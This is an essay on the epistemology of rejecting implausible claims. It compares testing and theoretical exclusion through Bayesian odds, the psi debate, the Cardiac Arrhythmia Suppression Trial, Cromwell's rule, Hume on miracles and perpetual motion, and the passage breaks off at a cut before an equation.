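# Testing and Theory as Grounds for Rejecting Implausible Claims

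## What it means to reject a claim, and how evidence changes its probability

People reject claims about the world on two main grounds. Sometimes a test doesn't confirm the claim, as when a new drug does no better than a sugar pill and doctors drop it. At other times scientists reject a claim without testing it because it conflicts with a theory they already accept, which is called theoretical exclusion. Physicists reject designs for perpetual motion machines this way, because such a machine would have to produce energy from nothing.

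Philosophers of science and epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, disagree about when testing alone or theory alone is enough to reject a claim. The disagreement matters most when the two conflict. Laboratories have reported positive results for effects that accepted theory seems to rule out, including cold fusion (nuclear fusion at room temperature) and precognition (perceiving events before they happen). Many odd claims have never been tested.

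### Three ways to dismiss a claim

Dismissing a claim can mean believing that it is false, declining to investigate it, or declining to look at evidence that somebody has already collected and offered. Declining to investigate is a decision about time and money. A reason for one of these is not necessarily a reason for the others, which is easy to miss because people often do all three at once.

A person can have good reason to believe a claim is false and still have good reason to check it. Suppose a colleague tells Anna that a truck has towed her car from the office parking lot. Anna parked legally an hour ago and has never seen a tow truck there, so she has good reason to believe the colleague is wrong. But the window is ten steps away and a towed car is expensive to recover, so she would be foolish not to look, or to ignore what else the colleague saw.

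Now suppose that Anna parked in a loading bay and thinks the odds are about even that the truck came. She is about to go into a two-hour meeting, and wherever the car is, she can't do anything about it until the meeting ends. So she has reason not to go and check, even though she doesn't believe the claim is false. If the colleague holds out a photograph, she will glance at it.

Or suppose that there is no meeting, but the colleague is a practical joker who keeps a picture of a tow truck on his phone and would show it to her whether or not the truck had come. The picture can't help her tell whether it came, so she can ignore it and walk down to the lot with an open mind.

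In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan drew a now-standard distinction between the context of acceptance, in which scientists ask whether to treat a theory as if it were true, and the context of pursuit, in which they ask whether to work on it further. Scientists can pursue a claim, spending time or money on investigating it, without believing it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) treat this as an economic choice in which researchers weigh what they might learn, and how likely they are to learn it, against the time and money required. They point out that scientists still explore the Ising model of magnets even though they know it grossly distorts real ones.

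Some philosophers think that a belief should end inquiry once it amounts to knowledge. Jane Friedman holds that someone who knows the answer to a question ought not to be inquiring into it, and John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley see some merit in the idea that a person who knows the coffee pot is off shouldn't go back to check. Woodard disagrees in *Why Double-Check?*, giving the example of a woman who knows that she locked her front door but tries the handle anyway to be sure. Woodard argues that a person can reasonably want the certainty that checking can bring, or a belief that will stand up better to later doubts, without first giving up what she knows.

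Refusing to look at evidence seems harder to defend, but Saul Kripke presented an argument for it in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published it a year later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car much like Anna's. If Anna knows that her car is in the lot, then any evidence that it isn't must be misleading, and people should disregard evidence they know to be misleading. By this argument, Anna may disregard the colleague, then the phone call from the towing company, and finally the empty parking space.

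Harman replied that getting new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once the towing company has called, Anna no longer knows where her car is, so she no longer knows that the call is misleading. Kripke saw that this reply doesn't apply to a dogmatist who makes sure never to receive the call. But the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering evidence maximizes expected value if it uses almost no resources, which counts against avoiding the call.

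Examining evidence often takes time, and the physicist Sean Carroll gave this as part of his reason for not examining the research on psi, the collective name for claimed telepathy, clairvoyance, precognition and psychokinesis (moving things by thought). "Life is too short to take every claim seriously," he wrote, in a passage that Williams (2019) quotes and criticizes in *Should We Accept Arguments from Skeptics to Ignore the Psi Data?* The psychologists Arthur Reber and James Alcock answered a review of psi experiments by Etzel Cardeña without examining the data, because, in words Williams also quotes, "the data are irrelevant". Cardeña (2019) complained in *The Data Are Irrelevant* that they had purposely not engaged with his analyses. Carroll granted the data a minuscule relevance, so Reber and Alcock made a much stronger claim, which needs a different defense.

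### What "no evidence" can mean

A reader can't tell from the phrase "there is no evidence for this" which of four situations a claim is in. The claim may never have been tested. It may have been tested with a null result, meaning that the test or search found no sign of the claimed effect or entity. One laboratory may have reported the effect and no other has reproduced it. Or accepted theory may forbid it, in which case any of the other three descriptions may also apply. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty Is as Hard as Breaking Any* (2021) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that science communicators use the phrase both for claims that are probably true but unchecked and for claims that solid evidence has shown to be false.

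How probable an untested claim is depends on what else we know. On the blog The Logic of Science, a herpetologist considers the suggestion that pouring Mountain Dew into a car's engine will improve its performance. He very confidently rejects it without an experiment because he knows how engines work. But many plants make chemicals that affect the body, sometimes for the better, so the reasonable answer about an unstudied medicinal herb is that nobody knows yet whether it works.

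Researchers often read too much into null results. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, a 2023 survey, found 278 such results in paper abstracts and classed 174 of them (63%) as worded like evidence that there was no effect. Only 71 made the weaker, correct statement that the difference was not statistically significant. As Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. Showing that an effect is absent requires other methods.

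A medical trial can count as negative even when its treatment is probably better than the control. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* reanalyzes 130 trials that counted as negative. Of the 113 main outcomes reported as ratios, 23 still had a probability above 90% that the treatment was better than the control. Starting from a heavily skeptical assumption about the treatments lowered that number only to 20.

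A single positive report is weak evidence. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, write that researchers seldom repeat other people's work because it brings little prestige. They cite an anonymous survey in which 67% of psychologists admitted to selectively reporting the studies that "worked". When selective reporting is common, a single published success may accompany several unpublished failures.

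### Three senses of "implausible"

A claim may be implausible because it conflicts with accepted theory. Homeopaths, for example, hold that diluting a remedy makes it stronger, even when no molecule of the original substance remains. This contradicts basic chemistry and pharmacology.

A claim may instead lack any known mechanism, which is a lesser fault. Newton gave no mechanism for gravity, yet physicists used his law successfully for more than two centuries before general relativity provided a deeper account. Williams uses this case against Reber and Alcock, who object that psi has no causal mechanism and that it conflicts with the order of cause and effect, thermodynamics, and the weakening of forces over distance. Williams is right to answer these objections separately, because the missing mechanism is a gap in knowledge, while the other three, if they hold, are contradictions.

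Some claims are merely surprising. The herpetologist at The Logic of Science imagines receiving blurry photographs said to show broad-headed skinks, a kind of lizard, in northern Michigan, well outside their known range. Even before opening the file, he would think the identification was very probably wrong. But no law of nature rules out skinks in Michigan. Accepting the sighting would mean correcting a range map, whereas accepting homeopathy would mean rejecting a good part of chemistry.

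### How evidence changes a probability

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives a way to put background knowledge and test results on one scale. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 to 4, for example, are a probability of 20%. In this form, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets it out, the rule is a single multiplication:

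posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds express the claim's prior probability, which is how probable it is given everything known before the test, including accepted theory and any earlier tests. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account.

If a claim has prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and an experiment gives a Bayes factor of 20 in its favor, the posterior odds are 1 to 50. The experiment is informative because it raises the claim's probability from about 0.1% to about 2%, but the claim is still almost certainly false. A second, independent result of the same strength would bring the odds to 2 to 5, and a third would bring them to 8 to 1. This arithmetic underlies the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The Stanford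 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says any reasonable logic of evidence should reflect that idea.

A Bayes factor below 1 lowers the odds that a claim is true. Earp and Trafimow imagine someone who admires a researcher and puts the odds that the researcher's finding is true at 50 to 1. Another laboratory then fails to reproduce the finding. If this failure is half as probable when the finding is true as when it is false, the Bayes factor is 0.5, and the admirer's odds should drop to 25 to 1, which is much lower but still leaves the admirer confident in the finding.

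Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* gives an example of about how much one null result can change a probability in practice. In December 2021 the *Financial Times* used the phrase "no evidence" in reporting a study that had failed to find that a new coronavirus variant was less lethal. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the consensus probability that it was less lethal fell from 72% to 63%, and later rose to 80%. If the study alone caused the fall, the forecasters were treating a variant that was no less lethal as only about 1.5 times as likely to produce that result as one that was less lethal.

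When multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor, most of the difficulty lies in determining the two numbers. Prior probabilities are often vague, and if someone sets a prior at exactly zero, no Bayes factor can raise it.

### What a test can show

How much a test should change a claim's probability depends on the test's quality. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. *Replication of null results* points out that a study with 80% power will miss a real effect of that size 20% of the time. If the same study would also give a null result 95% of the time when there is no effect, a null result has a Bayes factor of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and cuts the odds that the effect is real nearly fivefold. At 30% power, the Bayes factor is about 0.74, and a null result barely changes the odds. Rejecting a true claim is a false negative,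 and accepting a false one is a false positive.

A direct replication repeats an experiment and keeps everything thought to matter to the result, but not necessarily every other detail. When one team repeated a well-known study of how fast people walk, it timed them with laser beams, whereas the original had used students with stopwatches. Earp and Trafimow see no reason to count the more accurate timing against the replication.

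A test bears on a claim only if certain other things are true, such as that the instruments work. These are called auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, it follows only that the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false. In the 1960s, social psychologists were alarmed to find that people's attitudes did not seem to predict their behavior. The problem turned out to be largely the questionnaires. With better measures of attitude, researchers generally found strong correlations with behavior, or at least with intentions.

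### Four positions

On one view, nobody should dismiss a claim until a fair test has failed to confirm it, however badly it fits accepted theory. On another, a well-established theory rests on so much testing that scientists may reject claims that contradict it without further testing. A third approach is to use theory to set a claim's prior odds and tests to supply the Bayes factors, and to reject the claim when the resulting odds are low enough. On the remaining view, the threshold for rejecting a claim, or for no longer investigating it, depends on the consequences of a false positive and of a false negative.

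The four positions differ on what a failed test proves, since low power or a false auxiliary assumption can produce a null result for a true claim. They also differ on how far accepted theory can be relied on. A theory that has succeeded everywhere scientists have tried it may still be a poor guide to conditions they haven't tried. An effect it rules out may also be possible under an unconceived alternative, a theory that fits the evidence but that nobody has thought of yet. The positions differ too on where prior probabilities should come from, and on whether a prior can be so low that the evidence on offer isn't worth reading. Finally, they differ on whether the consequences of a mistake should influence what people believe or only what they pursue.

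## The case for testing before dismissing

Around 1899 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that the sentence "Do not block the way of inquiry" deserved a place on every wall of the city of philosophy. He thought people block inquiry when they assert things with absolute confidence, declare that nobody will ever know the answer to some question, or treat a law of nature as final and conclude that nothing can ever depart from the usual course of events. His example of this last mistake was the denial that stones fall from the sky, even though meteorites had always fallen.

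Peirce had been thinking about closed minds for decades. In *Four Methods of Settling Opinion*, a draft from 1872, he described people who pick an answer, keep repeating it to themselves, and turn "with contempt and hatred" from anything that might disturb it. Someone had once begged him not to read a certain newspaper. He later argued that this method fails because people keep meeting others who think differently and eventually suspect that the others may be right.

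Peirce's rule left him free to disbelieve a claim while he examined the evidence for it, as he did with telepathy. In 1886 Edmund Gurney and two colleagues at the Society for Psychical Research, a London group that studied such claims, published a book of about 700 reports of apparitions, many from around the time of somebody's death. They thought telepathy was the best explanation. The society's *Charles S Peirce* quotes Peirce as putting the odds against telepathy at "thousands to one". But he read the book closely enough to dispute individual cases, first in seven pages of small print and then, after Gurney replied, in 36 more. About nine years later he wrote that nobody had established telepathy but that it presented a serious problem "requiring respectful treatment".

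His friend William James, the psychologist and philosopher, put the danger more strongly. In an 1886 letter quoted in Psi Encyclopedia's *William James*, he complained that the scientifically trained people best able to judge the testimony about psychic phenomena would not even look at it. He granted that the field was full of deception, but he thought no source of it could compare with "a fixed belief that certain kinds of phenomenon are impossible". That belief keeps people from making the careful observations that might expose a fraud.

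Being willing to investigate a claim doesn't make someone a good judge of what they see. James sat with mediums and was sometimes disgusted, as when a much-praised one cheated with a guitar. But he also became convinced that another, Leonora Piper of Boston, knew things she could not have learned in any ordinary way.

### Theories tested over a limited range

James's warning matters because accepted theory is not always a reliable guide to what can happen. Scientists test a theory at particular speeds, temperatures and distances, and then apply it more widely. Newton's mechanics works extremely well for planets and cannonballs. But in 1964 the physicist William Bertozzi gave electrons so much energy that, by Newton's formula, they should have traveled at more than seven times the speed of light. They traveled at almost exactly the speed of light, as Einstein's theory of relativity predicts.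 A physicist in 1850 could have cited more than a century of successful tests to reject that result in advance, but none of those tests had involved anything moving nearly so fast.

In medicine, the gap between what researchers have tested and what they infer is often wider, because they know only parts of how the body works. Supporters of evidence-based medicine, a movement that took shape in the early 1990s, therefore rank comparative trials above reasoning from mechanism. In a comparative trial, some patients receive a treatment and others don't, and researchers count how many in each group recover or die, without needing to know how the treatment works. Reasoning from mechanism means inferring what a treatment will do from knowledge of the body. Howick notes in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011) that a leading scheme for ranking medical evidence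 omits it entirely.

Howick gives examples of how much doctors don't know. A standard chart of the body's chemical pathways comes with 49 explanatory notes, some of which record that nobody has worked out a step. Even when doctors know the pathways, they may not know what interfering with them will do. A 2006 review listed 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. On the other hand, people took aspirin for a century before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. In *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine*, Howick quotes the statisticians A. B. Hill and I. D. Hill, who thought that impartial comparisons would quickly have exposed the dangers of bloodletting, purging and starvation.

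Howick thinks trials can deal even with claims that sound absurd. In July 2000, Leonard Leibovici randomly divided 3,393 patients who had been in the hospital between 1990 and 1996 into two groups and arranged a prayer for the recovery of one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, years before the prayer, and both differences were statistically significant.

Howick argues that the trial's weaknesses are reason enough to doubt this result. Nobody needs to appeal to the principle that causes don't come after their effects, as many people would. Death rates were similar in the two groups. It is unclear whether Leibovici chose fever and length of stay as outcomes in advance, and anyone who compares enough outcomes will find a few that differ by chance. The typical hospital stay differed by only a day, which a slight, unnoticed bias could produce. If the effect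 were real, it should appear consistently in unbiased trials, and Howick says people should become less skeptical if it does.

This is a good answer to a trial with visible faults. But I suspect few readers would have searched so hard for faults if Leibovici had tested an antibiotic, and I doubt anyone would pay for the further trials.

Howick also does not think that trials are always necessary. A large goiter, a swelling of the thyroid gland, can press on the windpipe. Doctors already had strong evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goiters and is generally safe, so it should help these patients breathe. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that it did. Howick questions whether that trial was ethical.

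### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known warning in evidence-based medicine about relying on mechanisms comes from drugs that doctors gave to heart attack survivors in the 1980s. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, and many survivors then have premature beats, in which one of the main pumping chambers contracts too early. Survivors with many premature beats were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors also knew that such a beat could kill by setting off ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers and stops pumping blood.

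In 1984 the cardiologist J. Thomas Bigger and colleagues found that the link between the premature beats and death held even after they accounted for how well the heart pumped. This suggested that the beats were not only a sign of a badly damaged heart. Several drugs, including encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats, so it seemed to follow that the drugs would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), funded by the US National Institutes of Health, tested that conclusion. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an entry in a database of clinical trials, 27 medical centers began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400. The patients had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, to find one that suppressed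 the beats. Only the patients for whom this worked, about three quarters of those recruited, entered the main part of the trial, where they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. Neither they nor their doctors knew which they were receiving. The trial therefore tested the drugs only in people for whom the first part of the mechanism, suppressing the beats, worked as expected.

In April 1989, they stopped giving encainide and flecainide. By then, as the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes, 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. That is 7.7% against 3.0%, after an average of ten months. The fuller count in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) covers 1,498 patients:

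| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other nonfatal problems were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for them would have had no warning. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

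The investigators continued with moricizine, which had looked less dangerous. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they changed the rules to enroll patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. In August 1991, they stopped that part early too, again because of excess deaths. Howick cites an estimate that drugs of this kind killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War, though any such figure extrapolates from the trial to everyone who took the drugs.

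The philosopher Bennett Holman thinks Howick drew the wrong lesson. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes the disagreement. Bernard Lown, a prominent advocate of suppressing premature heartbeats, had recommended treatment for only a minority of patients. When experts met to decide what evidence US regulators should require, drug companies supported the cardiologist who led the panel, and most speakers favored counting premature beats rather than deaths. Manufacturers then published the same study several times and hired friendly researchers to teach other doctors. In Holman's view, doctors trusted the mechanism because companies had made a disputed hypothesis look settled.

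If Holman is right, the case is weaker evidence against reasoning from mechanism in general. But it gives a different reason to run trials, since outsiders often can't tell whether experts find a treatment plausible because of the physiology or because of who is paying for the seminars. The trial had to count deaths, because companies had already run many studies that counted premature beats, and those had favorable results.

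CAST also differs from a theoretical exclusion because the mechanism led doctors to accept a claim rather than reject one, but I don't think this matters much. If someone had suggested in 1986 that these drugs would more than double the death rate, doctors would have cited the same physiology to object, and they would have been wrong. (A few cardiologists did worry, because they had seen the drugs cause dangerous heart rhythms.) It matters more that the argument for the drugs had several steps and that nobody had adequately tested the last one, that fewer premature beats would mean fewer deaths. A theory whose every part has passed many tests might deserve much more trust. So although CAST is a strong reason to test what cardiologists infer from physiology, it is a weak reason to test a perpetual motion machine.

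Trials also have a limited range. The 1989 report warned that nobody knew whether its results applied to other kinds of patients. Two later reviews, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, report that doctors still came to avoid flecainide in people with many other kinds of heart disease, without direct evidence that it harmed them.

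### Data that nobody collects

If scientists wrongly think a claim is worth testing, the tests will usually come out negative and they will lose interest. But if they wrongly dismiss a claim without testing it, they get no results that could correct the mistake, so it can last indefinitely. In 2001, the organizational researchers Jerker Denrell and James March described a similar pattern and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterward avoided cold ones too.

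The lack of data can even seem to justify the original dismissal. People correctly say that there is no evidence for the claim, but that is only because nobody has looked. The enthusiasts who do look may have little money or training, and their poor experiments give everyone else another reason to stay away. James was partly complaining about this when he criticized scientists who would not look.

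Expectations can also lead researchers to overlook data they already have. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier trial of lorcainide, another drug against arrhythmias, in 95 patients with suspected heart attacks. Within six weeks, nine of the 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. The investigators judged lorcainide effective because it suppressed arrhythmias, and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival. They ran the trial in 1980, attributed the deaths to chance, and did not publish the results until 1993, four years after CAST's preliminary report.

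An obvious answer is that people who believe a claim can test it themselves. The neurologist Steven Novella gives this answer in his article *In Defense of Prior Probability* (2015), on the website of The NESS, a skeptics' society. A reader had written to him, worried that if aliens were secretly visiting Earth, scientists might never find out, because they could always demand slightly better evidence than anyone had produced. Novella accepts that considering plausibility will lead scientists to miss some true claims, but he thinks ignoring it would lead them to accept far more false ones. He also thinks anyone who feels unfairly rejected can produce high-quality evidence.

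Leaving the testing of a claim to the people who believe it is fair when a good experiment is cheap. Somebody who claims to see hidden playing cards needs a deck of cards and an honest assistant. But it took a government agency, 27 medical centers and well over a thousand patients to show that two popular drugs were killing people, and the companies selling the drugs had little reason to find out. If claims like that one are left to believers to test, the testing probably won't happen.

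### Cromwell's rule

In 1650 Oliver Cromwell wrote to the leaders of the Church of Scotland and begged them to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The statistician Dennis Lindley later gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice that nobody should assign a probability of exactly zero to anything that is logically possible. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why. For a claim with prior odds of zero,

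posterior odds = 0 × Bayes factor = 0

and this is so however large the Bayes factor is.

Evidence can raise a tiny probability, but not a probability of zero. Suppose Maria puts the odds of a claim at 1 to a billion, and independent experiments keep giving Bayes factors of 20 in its favor. After seven of them, she should think the claim is slightly more likely true than false, since 20 to the seventh power is 1.28 billion. Her brother, who started at zero, would still be at zero after seven thousand. Lindley advised leaving a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

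Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) side firmly with the skeptics, but they accept in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* that a low prior probability doesn't justify automatically rejecting paranormal claims unless that probability is exactly zero, as it would be for a claim that contradicts itself.

Reber and Alcock said that the data from the psi experiments Cardeña defends were irrelevant. Under the formula, that is true only if the prior odds are zero or the Bayes factor is exactly 1, meaning that the data were equally likely whether or not the claim is true. The practical joker's picture of a tow truck was irrelevant to Anna for the second reason, and she could judge this because she knew how the joker behaved. Somebody who dismisses an experiment for the same reason needs to know something about how the experimenters got their results, and usually has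 to read at least part of the report to find out.

But Cromwell's rule doesn't require anyone to run a test. Maria could have started at odds of 1 to 10³⁰ without breaking it, and she would then have needed 24 of those experiments instead of seven. A person can follow the rule and still start with odds so low that no evidence she is likely to meet would change her mind.

### Too many claims to test

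In 1952 the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined claiming that a china teapot was orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars. If he added that the teapot was too small for any telescope to detect, nobody could prove him wrong. He thought it would be nonsense, though, to say that people therefore had no right to doubt it. Russell was writing about religion, but his example is also a problem for anyone who wants a test before every dismissal. Nobody has looked for the teapot, so a person who refuses to dismiss anything untested has to keep an open mind about it, and about any similar object that nobody has looked for.

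A defender of testing could reply that people do have evidence about the teapot, since potters make teapots on Earth and nobody is known to have launched one into orbit around the sun. The reply is good, but it gives up the strict version of the position because it allows people to reject a claim based on observations of other things.

Some claims also can't be settled by any amount of testing. Pigliucci and Boudry point out that proving no alien spaceship ever visits Earth would require watching the planet's entire surface all the time. Investigators can explain individual sightings, but even committed skeptics admit that a small share, at most 10%, remain unexplained, so a skeptic who accepts every challenge will never finish. People can also go on defending a claim indefinitely because nobody has ruled it out, which is how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defended its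 2025 statement on vaccines and autism.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the mistake happens earlier, when someone picks a claim to discuss. In a 2009 essay, he imagined police investigating a murder in a city of a million people, with no witnesses and no fingerprints. A detective suggests considering whether Mortimer Snodgrass did it. He admits that he has no evidence against Snodgrass, but says it could have been him. Yudkowsky called this privileging the hypothesis. Investigating Snodgrass would be unfair to him, and arguing that the police mustn't dismiss the idea before testing it wouldn't justify the investigation.

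If all million inhabitants are equally likely to be the murderer, the detective is missing about 20 bits of evidence against Snodgrass. One bit of evidence is a Bayes factor of 2, so each bit doubles the odds. The odds that it was Snodgrass start at 1 to 999,999, and twenty doublings multiply them by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which makes them slightly better than even. In general, singling out one of N equally likely hypotheses takes about log₂ N bits, which is 19.9 for a million.

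Raising the probability from one in a million to 1% takes about 13 of those 20 bits, so we should already have most of the evidence for a claim by the time it deserves serious discussion. A positive result from an experiment with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate has a Bayes factor of 0.80/0.05, or 16, which is four bits. Supplying all 20 bits would take five independent results like this.

Testing all million hypotheses wouldn't get around this. If scientists ran that experiment once for each, about 50,000 false hypotheses would pass. If they kept retesting whatever passed, they could expect to eliminate nearly all the false ones by the end of the fifth round. But the true hypothesis would also have to pass all five rounds, and at 80% power it would do so only about a third of the time. They would also have run more than a million experiments.

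Real claims are rarely equally likely. People usually suggest that an herb relieves headaches because somebody took it and felt better, which provides a bit or two of evidence. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because there are many herbs and many headaches to try them on.

### Evidence that somebody has already collected

The large number of untested claims is a good reason to give most of them a low probability and not to investigate them. Peirce would not have objected, since he wrote about the economy of research and advised scientists to give priority to hypotheses that take few resources to test. But the number of claims is a much worse reason to ignore an experiment that somebody has already done, because only a small fraction of possible claims have been tested, and reading a report takes far less work than producing one.

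Writers who are quick to dismiss untested claims generally accept that strong evidence could change their minds. The herpetologist at The Logic of Science thinks people can confidently reject astrology without testing it, but would have to consider extraordinary evidence if it arose. Novella says that high-quality evidence trumps everything else. So the supporters of testing seem to have won this part of the argument, at least in principle.

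I think the case for testing before dismissing is weaker than it appears. I. J. Good's proof that gathering evidence is worthwhile assumes that doing so takes almost no time or effort, but reading hundreds of reports takes a lot of both. People also tend to present the results that came out well. If enough false claims are tested once, thousands of them will have a positive result, and the supporters of each can ask for it to be considered.

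Suppose that David, a busy cardiologist, thinks a claim has a one in a million chance of being true, and somebody hands him a sound experiment that supports it with a Bayes factor of 16. If he reads it, he should raise the probability to about one in 62,500. That wouldn't change how he treats his patients, so he can reasonably skip it. He is not being dogmatic, as long as he would read something that could change what he does.

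But every other cardiologist can reason the same way about every experiment. Five of these results together would bring the claim to about even odds, but if each reader sets each one aside as too weak to matter alone, nobody will notice that there are five. The profession would then behave as if it had set the probability at zero. So even if David has no duty to look, somebody in his field needs to count these results, and must be able to find them to do so. Nine deaths against one among 95 patients wouldn't have proved in 1980 that drugs like lorcainide were killing people, but if the investigators had published that result, someone might have called for a larger trial years before CAST.

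## The case for rejecting what established theory forbids

Physicists don't keep a tally of results in favor of perpetual motion machines, and few people think they should. The case for rejecting such machines untested is that people have, in effect, already tested them. Every measurement that agrees with the conservation of energy is evidence against any machine that would violate it, including those nobody has designed yet.

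### Hume on miracles

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Miracles*, a chapter of a book he published in 1748. Hume defined a miracle as a violation of the laws of nature, which he said "a firm and unalterable experience" had established. People know that lead doesn't hang in the air by itself because nobody has found otherwise. All of that experience is therefore evidence against any report of a miracle. The only evidence for the miracle is the report itself, and people lie, make mistakes and enjoy a good story.

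Hume concluded that testimony can't establish a miracle unless its being false would be even more miraculous than the event. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a report makes an event more likely than not only if

Bayes factor of the report > odds against the event

Suppose the odds against an event are a billion to one. A witness would certainly report it if it happened, and has one chance in a million of reporting it if it didn't. The witness's report then has a Bayes factor of a million, which is very good for a witness, but the odds are still a thousand to one against the event.

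Hume thought testimony could sometimes be enough to establish an extraordinary event. If writers in every language agreed that the whole earth had gone dark for eight days in January 1600, and travelers found the same story everywhere, he would accept it and look for the cause. But if every historian of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, spent a month in her tomb and then returned to rule for three more years, he would not believe it.

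The philosopher John Earman attacked all this in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, calls the attack "abusive and merciless", but parts of it are hard to answer. Hume can call experience uniform only if he has already rejected the reports of people who say they experienced something else, and whether to reject them is the question. Earman also reads Hume as moving from "this has happened every time" to "this is certain to happen next time", which gives an exception a probability of zero and so breaks Cromwell's rule. Physicists don't reason that way. They have watched more than 10³³ protons for years without seeing one decay, and they are still watching. (Richard Price had raised similar objections while Hume was alive.)

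Earman thinks the maxim about testimony is trivial too, because following it just means believing a miracle when the evidence makes it more likely than not, which is roughly the inequality above. The advice is still useful, since people often ask how honest a witness is and forget to ask how improbable the story was. But it sets no limit on what testimony can establish. Ten independent witnesses, each with a Bayes factor of only 10, would overcome odds of a billion to one, though it is hard to find ten who haven't talked to each other.

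Hume's discussion of frost has held up better than his general account of experience. He described an Indian prince who had always lived in a hot country and refused to believe that water could turn solid. Hume thought the prince was right to demand strong testimony, but denied that frost contradicted his experience, which covered only warm weather. People in Sumatra, he wrote, had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they could not be sure what it would do there. Uniform experience is much weaker evidence about conditions people have not experienced than about those they have.

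### The Paris Academy stops examining perpetual motion

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposed perpetual motion machines. It also stopped examining solutions to three old geometry problems: doubling the cube, trisecting the angle and squaring the circle.

The academicians rejected the machines on physical grounds. Even without friction or air resistance, they argued, a force can only produce an effect equal to its cause, so a finite force can keep acting forever only if its effect in any finite time is infinitely small. Without friction, a moving wheel would keep turning as long as it drove nothing else, but inventors wanted machines that could grind flour or pump water.

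They also argued on humane grounds that this kind of research was expensive and had ruined more than one family, and that skilled mechanics who could have done valuable work had wasted their money and talent on it.

For the geometry problems, the academicians relied on their own records. They reported that in more than seventy years, nobody who sent in a solution had understood what made the problem difficult. That gave them good reason to expect the same of future senders and to stop reading submissions, but it didn't prove that the problems had no solution. Ferdinand von Lindemann was the first to prove, in 1882, that squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible.

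The physical argument was stronger, but its scope was limited. Physicists didn't formulate the general law of conservation of energy until the 1840s, so the academicians relied on what they knew of wheels, weights and springs. When Alessandro Volta announced the first electric battery in 1800, he described the current as a perpetual motion and admitted that this might seem paradoxical. A physicist who dismissed the battery because of the Academy's rule would have missed one of the most important inventions of the century. Volta was wrong that the current was perpetual, since a battery runs down as it uses up its chemicals, but people learned this by studying batteries.

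The US Patent and Trademark Office has a less strict policy. Its examiners don't normally ask inventors for a working model, but their manual makes an exception for perpetual motion machines. This leaves a small chance of discovering that the theory is wrong, and the inventor pays for the model.

### A theory with its own limits built in

Physicists could not have predicted from Newton's mechanics alone that it would fail for Bertozzi's very fast electrons. The physicist Sean Carroll thinks modern physics no longer has this weakness, at least for everyday objects. He argued this in a blog post, *Telekinesis and Quantum Field Theory* (2008), and more carefully in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021).

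Carroll compares today's theory with Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between masses M and m at a distance r is

F = GMm/r²

Newton's law of gravity becomes inaccurate where gravity is strong, and astronomers noticed the error in Mercury's orbit. Before anyone checked, it could just as well have failed where gravity is very weak, for fast objects, or for antimatter. Physicists couldn't work out from the formula where it would fail, so they had to test it.

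In quantum field theory, particles are vibrations of fields that fill all of space, so an electron is a vibration of the electron field. An *effective* field theory describes only what happens below some chosen energy, called the cutoff and written Λ. It can ignore the details of what happens above the cutoff because of work by the physicist Kenneth Wilson in the 1970s. Wilson showed that high-energy processes, whatever they are, affect low-energy ones only by changing the coefficients in the low-energy equations. For a single simple field φ, the potential energy looks like this:

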